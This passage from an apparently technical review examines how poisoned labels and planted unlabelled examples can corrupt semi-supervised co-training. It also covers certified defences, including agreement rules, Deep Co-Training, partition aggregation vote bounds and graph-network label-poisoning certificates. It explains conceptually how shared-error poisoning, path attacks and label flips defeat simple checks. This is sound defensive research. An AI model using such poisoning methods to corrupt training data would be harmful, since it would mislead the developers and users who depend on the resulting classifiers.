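This defence may not stop an attack. If all five predictions give a planted conference site a 99% probability of being a course page, the mutual information is 0 and the label looks reliable. The label on a planted copy of a seed example would probably look reliable for the same reason. The teacher would also miss many targeted attacks, because its feedback comes from performance on clean examples, where Carlini's poisoned models did as well as clean models. Training the classifiers to be confident about uncertain examples could help an attacker whose planted examples lie near the boundary between classes.

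### Requiring two models to agree

A simpler rule accepts a label only when both classifiers give it. This makes an attack harder for someone who controls one view, and it also removes many accidental mistakes. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 6% of pages and the other on 12%, and their errors are independent. They agree on about 83% of pages, and fewer than 1% of those labels are wrong.

The rule fails once both classifiers have learned the same error. Suppose a dishonest annotator labels a conference site as a course page in the seed data. The page-based classifier learns that "programme committee" is a sign of a course page, and the hyperlink-based classifier learns the same about "annual workshop". Suppose also that 50 of 1,000 unlabelled pages are conference sites with this wording, and that both classifiers mislabel all 50. Their errors on the other 950 pages are still independent.

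| Labels for 1,000 pages | Independent errors only | With the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers agree | 834 | 843 |
| Both agree and are wrong | 7 | 57 |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 0.9% | 6.7% |

The share of wrong labels rises almost eightfold, even though the classifiers agree slightly more often. If the classifiers are also very confident about the conference sites, top-K selection could take those first, and the share of wrong labels among the selected pages would then be much higher than 6.7%.

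Some defences check each label against a second estimate of the example's class. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which concerns labelled data, represents each class by a prototype, a typical point in the model's internal representation. The method trains on an example only if its given label matches the class of the nearest prototype.

Checking whether the two models agree on a label can catch a false label that looks out of place. It does little against a backdoor that relies on correct labels, because two accurate models will agree on them. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) makes the same point about simple label checks and recommends examining the model's internal representations instead. There appear to be no published tests of an agreement rule in two-view co-training against an attacker who knew about the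 rule.

### Keeping two networks different

Agreement is more informative when the models don't share the same weaknesses. Qiao, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Recognition*, tried to keep the weaknesses of two networks different even though both receive the same images. They used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to mislead a network.

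The two networks are trained to label the seed images correctly and to give similar predictions for each unlabelled image. Each is also trained to resist the adversarial examples that mislead the other. For example, if the first network labels a picture "dog" but a small change makes it answer "cat", the second network is trained to give the altered picture the first network's original answer, "dog".

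With 4,000 seed labels on CIFAR-10, two networks trained this way had an average error rate of 9.0%, compared with 10.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Using four networks reduced the error rate to 8.5%, and eight reduced it to 8.4%. On the house-number images with 1,000 seed labels, two networks had an error rate of 3.6%.

The third goal mattered most late in training. Without it, accuracy on the house numbers rose, then dropped suddenly around epoch 400 of 600. At the same time, adversarial examples made for one network began to mislead the other much more effectively. Qiao and colleagues concluded that the networks had collapsed into each other, so neither could correct the other's mistakes.

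Deep Co-Training doesn't rank examples by confidence, so a planted image can't gain extra influence through a high confidence score. However, the networks train on every unlabelled image, including planted ones, and the second goal pushes them to agree on all of them. The third goal makes them differ only in which small changes mislead them. If the first network labels a planted picture of a dog "horse", the second learns to answer "horse" for both the original picture and its altered copy. Qiao and colleagues didn't test the method against an attacker, so it is unknown whether the difference between the networks would stop a poisoned label from spreading.

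### Better pseudo-labels for adversarial training

*Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* proposes robust co-training, which uses Deep Co-Training for a different purpose, to help produce a network that, once trained, resists small changes to its inputs. Such networks need a lot of labelled data, so the method first trains two networks to label the unlabelled images and takes the pseudo-labels from one of them. It then uses adversarial training to teach a new network from images altered to mislead it.

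The baseline, a single network trained only on the seed labels, labelled about 73% of the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images correctly. The co-trained pair raised this to between 80% and 90%, depending on the amount of unlabelled data. On the house-number images, label accuracy rose from about 82% to between 89% and 92%. The better labels made the final network more accurate on both ordinary and altered test images.

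Part of this gain comes from using the unlabelled data, which the baseline network never did. A separate comparison with ordinary co-training shows the effect of keeping the networks different. Without adversarial examples, the difference between the two networks' predictions fell almost to zero after about 350 epochs. When training included adversarial examples, the difference stayed above zero and the pseudo-labels were more accurate.

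The attacker in these tests altered images only after training had finished, using a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes an image in several small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error. The changes on CIFAR-10 were limited to about 8 brightness levels out of 255. In their tests of TRiCo, He and colleagues also used PGD.

Good results against PGD don't show that a network resists poisoned training data, because adversarial training treats the training labels as correct. If a planted picture of a dog has the pseudo-label "horse", adversarial training finds small changes to the picture that weaken that answer, then trains the network to still answer "horse" on the changed pictures. This could help a path attack, because it encourages the network to give nearby images the same label.

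A backdoor pattern also differs from the changes in a PGD test because it can be large enough to see. Resistance to changes of 8 brightness levels doesn't remove the link the network has learned between the pattern and a class. To find out whether robust co-training protects against poisoning, researchers would have to let an attacker choose examples with the method in mind and plant them in the unlabelled data before the first two networks start labelling it.

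## Certified limits on the damage from poisoned labels

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another, but a certificate proves that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction. Researchers have certified predictions against flipped labels by dividing the labels into separate groups, and one recent method adds pseudo-labels within each group. The strongest of these guarantees assume clean unlabelled data, which an operator who collects web pages can't take for granted.

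### One flipped label, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into groups, trains one model on each group and has the models vote on every new example. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only that example's content. For images, the group number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by the number of groups. Altering one example therefore can't move any other example to a new group.

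Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random seeds. If an attack doesn't alter a group's data, that group's model is exactly the same as it would have been without the attack.

In the semi-supervised version, the attacker can only flip labels. Each model gets the labels in its own group and all the training examples with their labels removed. The developer sorts the examples by content and assigns them to groups in turn, which makes the groups equal in size. One flipped label therefore affects only one group and changes at most one vote.

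The bound follows from counting votes. Suppose that the winning class has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂. The worst that one flip can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. After *r* flips, the winner still has at least *n*₁ − *r* votes and the runner-up has at most *n*₂ + *r*. The winner can't lose while

2*r* < *n*₁ − *n*₂.

If 2*r* equals the lead, the vote may be tied, and the result depends on the tie rule. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the class with the lower number. For 80 models that vote 60 to 20, the worst case looks like this:

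| Flipped labels | Votes for the original winner | Votes for the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 19 | 41 | 39 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 21 | 39 | 41 |

The prediction holds after 20 flips if ties go to the original winner, and after 19 if they don't. Even if all 80 models agree, the certificate covers at most 40 flips, so the number of groups limits the size of attack it can guarantee against.

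With more than two classes, the way the wrong votes are spread also matters. Suppose 50 of 80 models choose the right class out of seven. If the other 30 votes are split evenly among the six wrong classes, the lead is 45 votes and the prediction survives 22 flips. If all 30 go to the same wrong class, the lead is only 20 and the prediction survives at most 10.

### How much the clean unlabelled data contribute

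More groups allow a larger certificate but leave fewer labels for each model. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. In the semi-supervised version, they learned general image features from all the images without labels, then trained a simple classifier on each group's labels. In the general version, each model saw only its group's images and labels, and the attacker could add or remove whole examples.

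| Groups | Accuracy, semi-supervised | Label flips survived | Accuracy, general | Added or removed images survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.9% | 25 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 90.3% | 124 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 44.5% | none |

Each number of flips or images is the size of the largest attack under which at least half of the test images keep a correct prediction. With 1,000 groups, there is no such number for the general version because it classified fewer than half of the images correctly even without an attack.

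The semi-supervised version got most of its advantage from sharing the unlabelled images among all its models. A single planted image could therefore influence every model, so the proof no longer holds if an attacker can add unlabelled data. The general version covers added images, but its guarantee held for half of the test images only up to nine additions. Carlini's path attack on the same dataset used about 50.

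Clean unlabelled data can greatly limit the damage from poisoned labels. In an extreme case, Levine and Feizi sorted 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s into two clusters without using labels. They then put each label in its own group, so that each was in effect one vote on which cluster contained the 1s. The labels were needed only for this choice, because the clustering had already separated the digits. The system was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction survived 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels.

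*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) considers a learner that needs *n* clean examples to classify an input reliably. If *N* training examples are divided into groups and a model trained on each group votes, the vote can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to *N*/*n*. If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A method that learns from fewer labels allows more groups, and so a guarantee against more poisoned examples, which is a reason to try pseudo-labels.

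### Pseudo-labels inside each group

Labels are much scarcer in typical graph datasets than in CIFAR-10, and single graph networks can be fragile. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) found that flipping one label could reduce a graph network's accuracy by 50% on a social network of 34 karate club members.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied partitioning to such data in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. One of their datasets, Cora-ML, is a citation graph of 2,810 research papers on seven topics. They trained on the labels of 843 papers, so 80 groups have only about ten labels each. If the topics were equally common, about nine in ten groups of that size would lack labels for at least one topic.

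With plain partitioning, the vote of 80 graph networks was right for close to 40% of the test papers. A single network trained on all 843 labels reached 78.8%.

Gosch and colleagues therefore enlarge each group's labels before training its final model:

1. Assign each label to a group using a hash, a fixed scrambling function, of the paper's features.
2. Spread the group's labels along the citations, and add the 50 highest-scoring papers for each topic as pseudo-labels.
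3. Train a graph network on the enlarged set, and add its 50 most confident predictions for each topic.
4. Train the group's final network on all these labels.

Step 2 is label propagation. Each paper has a score for every topic, and these scores form a table *S*. The table *Y* contains the group's original labels, and *A* is the table of citations, rescaled so that papers with many connections don't dominate. The scores are updated by the rule

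*S*(new) = α*A* *S*(old) + (1 − α)*Y*.

With α set to 0.9, nine-tenths of the weight goes to the scores of neighbouring papers and one-tenth to the original labels. The update repeats until the scores settle, up to a maximum of 100 passes.

Steps 2 and 3 can each add 350 pseudo-labels, so a group with ten original labels can gain up to 700. At that maximum, original labels make up about 1.4% of the group's training set, compared with 5% at the end of the web-page experiment.

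### A different meaning of "co-training"

Gosch and colleagues call the propagation step co-training. They took the idea from *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018). That 2018 work, which cites Blum and Mitchell, used a random walk on a graph to find the papers closest to the labelled ones in each class, then added them to a graph network's training data.

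This differs from two-view co-training in two ways. First, labels pass only from the propagation step to the network. Second, both use the citations, though the network also uses the papers' text, so a misleading citation can cause errors in both.

The selection rule is much closer to Blum and Mitchell's. Each step takes a fixed number of top-ranked examples per class, and no later step removes them. The results are therefore useful evidence about ranked pseudo-labels, but little evidence about whether a second view can correct mistakes.

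### Results on the citation graph

Enlarging the groups raised the vote's accuracy on Cora-ML from close to 40% to about 80%. This is slightly above the single network's 78.8%, but the single network had no pseudo-labels.

Gosch and colleagues then plotted certified accuracy, the share of test papers that the vote provably still classifies correctly after a given number of label flips. With no flips, this is ordinary accuracy. Plain partitioning starts near 40% and offers little protection. With the enlarged groups, certified accuracy starts near 80% and falls more slowly as the number of flips grows. With 80 groups, no paper can have a guarantee beyond 40 flips, or 4.7% of the training labels.

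The improvement carried over to NodeFormer, a newer type of graph model, where certified accuracy rose from 20% to over 70% with 40 groups. The method also improved the curves on PubMed, a larger citation graph, with 500 groups. On Cora-ML, however, using more than 100 groups was impractical because some groups would have had no labels.

Propagation followed by self-training generally worked better than the reverse order. Gosch and colleagues explain that a network has to learn useful features from about ten labels, whereas propagation can use the citations immediately. The 2018 results support this. When 0.5% of the papers in Cora, a related citation graph, were labelled, a graph network alone was 42.6% accurate. Self-training raised this to 53.7% and the random walk to 56.6%. When 5% of the papers in CiteSeer, a third citation graph, were labelled, self-training raised accuracy from 69.5%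 to 71.0%, but the random walk lowered it to 65.5%. Propagation seems most useful when a network has very few labels to learn from.

Gosch and colleagues tested further rounds on PubMed with 200 groups, in a version that also added artificial links between papers. The first round brought a large improvement, and later rounds brought only marginal ones.

### How many labels to add

The number of pseudo-labels per class works like K in top-K selection. In an appendix, Gosch and colleagues varied it on Cora-ML with 80 groups. Adding 1 or 10 per class gave the final network too little to learn from, and adding 600 or more gave it too many poor labels. Roughly 50 to 200 worked best, and they chose 50 partly because it required less computation.

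With seven topics, a quota of 600 labels per topic requires 4,200 labels, but the graph has only 2,810 papers. Even with perfect ranking, the method would have to give some papers a wrong topic. A quota of 200 requires 1,400 labels, about half the graph, so the method can skip the papers that are hardest to classify.

The certificate holds at any of these settings, because the proof doesn't require the pseudo-labels to be correct. Poor pseudo-labels make the models disagree more, which reduces the lead and therefore the number of flips the vote can tolerate.

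### Errors stay inside their group

Suppose an attacker flips one of a group's ten labels. Propagation may spread the false label to dozens of papers, and the network may then learn from them and add more false labels. Even if all of the group's pseudo-labels end up wrong, the attacker has changed only one vote out of 80.

Partitioning protects the vote by preventing errors in one group from reaching the others. In a single training set, an early mistake and those that follow from it all affect the same classifiers. Partitioning doesn't lower the feedback rate inside a group, and may raise it because each group has so few correct labels.

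This works only if the groups never exchange labels. If the 80 models put their pseudo-labels into a shared set, as Blum and Mitchell's two classifiers do, one flipped label could change all 80 votes. The same is true if they share a confidence threshold that depends on the labels.

An operator could instead run a complete two-view co-training loop inside each group. The vote-margin bound would apply to flipped seed labels as long as the unlabelled data were clean and all random seeds were fixed. However, the web-page experiment started with only three labelled course pages, so at most three groups could contain one. If three models all agree, their majority vote can survive one flipped label. The operator also couldn't ensure that each group received a course page, because assigning examples by label would let a flipped label move examples between groups.

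### Poisoned edges, features and unlabelled examples

The label certificate assumes that the graph's edges and the papers' features are clean. All 80 models use the full citation graph, so one false citation could affect every model. The rule that forms the groups also depends on the features, so an attacker who changed them could move labels between groups.

Gosch and colleagues have a separate certificate for altered edges, which divides the edges into groups. To be useful, it has to certify a higher accuracy than that of a network that ignores edges, since altered edges can't harm such a network. On Cora-ML, a network that ignores edges is 74.0% accurate. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) covers altered edges, nodes and features, but not labels. When Gosch and colleagues ran that paper's code, its certified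 accuracy against altered edges was below that of a network that ignored edges.

Protecting labels and edges together is even harder, because each group contains few labels and few edges. On the smaller datasets, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten groups and got almost no guarantee against even one altered label or edge.

The pseudo-labelling also relies on connected papers usually sharing a topic. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when about 60% of the edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges do. Web pages may not follow this pattern, since a course page often links to its lecturer's home page. Blum and Mitchell's hyperlink-based classifier avoids this problem because it uses the words in a link and doesn't depend on the two pages having the same class.

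The label certificate also wouldn't cover a planted unlabelled page. Gosch and colleagues' general theorem allows a developer to divide any kind of untrusted data into separate groups, including unlabelled pages. Each model would then train on only a fraction of those pages, and co-training would lose much of the unlabelled data that makes it useful.

### When one flip isn't enough to change a vote

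The vote-margin bound assumes that one flipped label could change any model's vote. This may be realistic for a model trained on ten labels, but changing the vote of a model trained on 5,000 may take many flips. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) measured how much this assumption understates protection in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*.

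The method calculates how many label flips it takes to change each model's vote to each other class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that would alter the result with the fewest flips. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the original winner loses ties. The attacker must change three votes, so the vote-margin bound guarantees only that the prediction survives two flips. If changing each vote takes 30 flips, the attacker needs 90, and the prediction survives 89.

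Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many training labels an attacker must flip to change one model's vote. They use very wide neural networks, whose training is easier to describe mathematically. With strong enough regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, one type of network behaves like a vote among the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the new example. Suppose that four positive training examples have similarities of 5, 4, 4 and 3 to a new example, and one negative example has a similarity of 3. The total is 16 − 3 = 13, so the prediction is positive. Flipping the most similar label lowers the total to 3, and then flipping one of the next two lowers it to −5. The attacker therefore needs exactly two flips, and does best by starting with the most influential labels. With more than two classes, the method gives close bounds instead of exact values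 for the number of flips needed to reach a particular class.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested another type of wide network, trained with a regression loss and strong regularisation. With ten groups, the median correct prediction survived 219 label flips, whereas the vote-margin bound can guarantee at most five. The median fell to 173 with 1,000 groups. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the median fell from 356 flips with 12 groups to 82 with 1,200.

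More groups can therefore make the real system weaker while making the simple bound look stronger. On several datasets, a single model trained on all the labels had higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same kind. But 219 flips is fewer than the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified with 1,000 groups and a different classifier, even though their median included all the test images, not only those classified correctly. The exact method reveals protection that the simple bound misses, but systems with few groups are not always better than systems with many.

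The advantage also depends on the models. With weak regularisation, a few flips could change a vote even in a large group, and the two bounds were close. They also converged as the number of groups grew. The groups on Cora-ML are so small that exact certification might add little there, although the pseudo-labels make this hard to predict.

Sabanayagam and colleagues' earlier exact method can be compared directly with Gosch and colleagues' method on a two-class version of Cora-ML with only 20 to 40 labels. With 5% of the labels flipped, certified accuracy was 68.7% for the exact method and 66.5% for Gosch and colleagues' method. With 10% flipped, it was 32.6% and 36.2%, respectively. The exact method can have the lower figure because it measures the robustness of its own model, which isn't necessarily the most robust one. At 5%, Gosch and colleagues' result had a standard deviation of 17.8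 points, so the comparison is very uncertain.

Certified accuracy is pessimistic for a second reason: it usually lets the attacker choose a different set of label flips for each test example. In practice, the operator trains once, so the attacker must use the same flips for every test example. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore also calculate a collective certificate for the whole test set, and *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives one for partitioned models.

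Exact certification isn't yet available for ordinary co-training. The existing method's guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks, although they become more accurate for real networks as the width grows. The calculations also assume that a model trains on a fixed set of examples, but in co-training one flipped seed label can change every later selection. An exact certificate would have to account for every possible sequence of selections. The vote-margin bound avoids this by assuming that the affected model's vote is lost.
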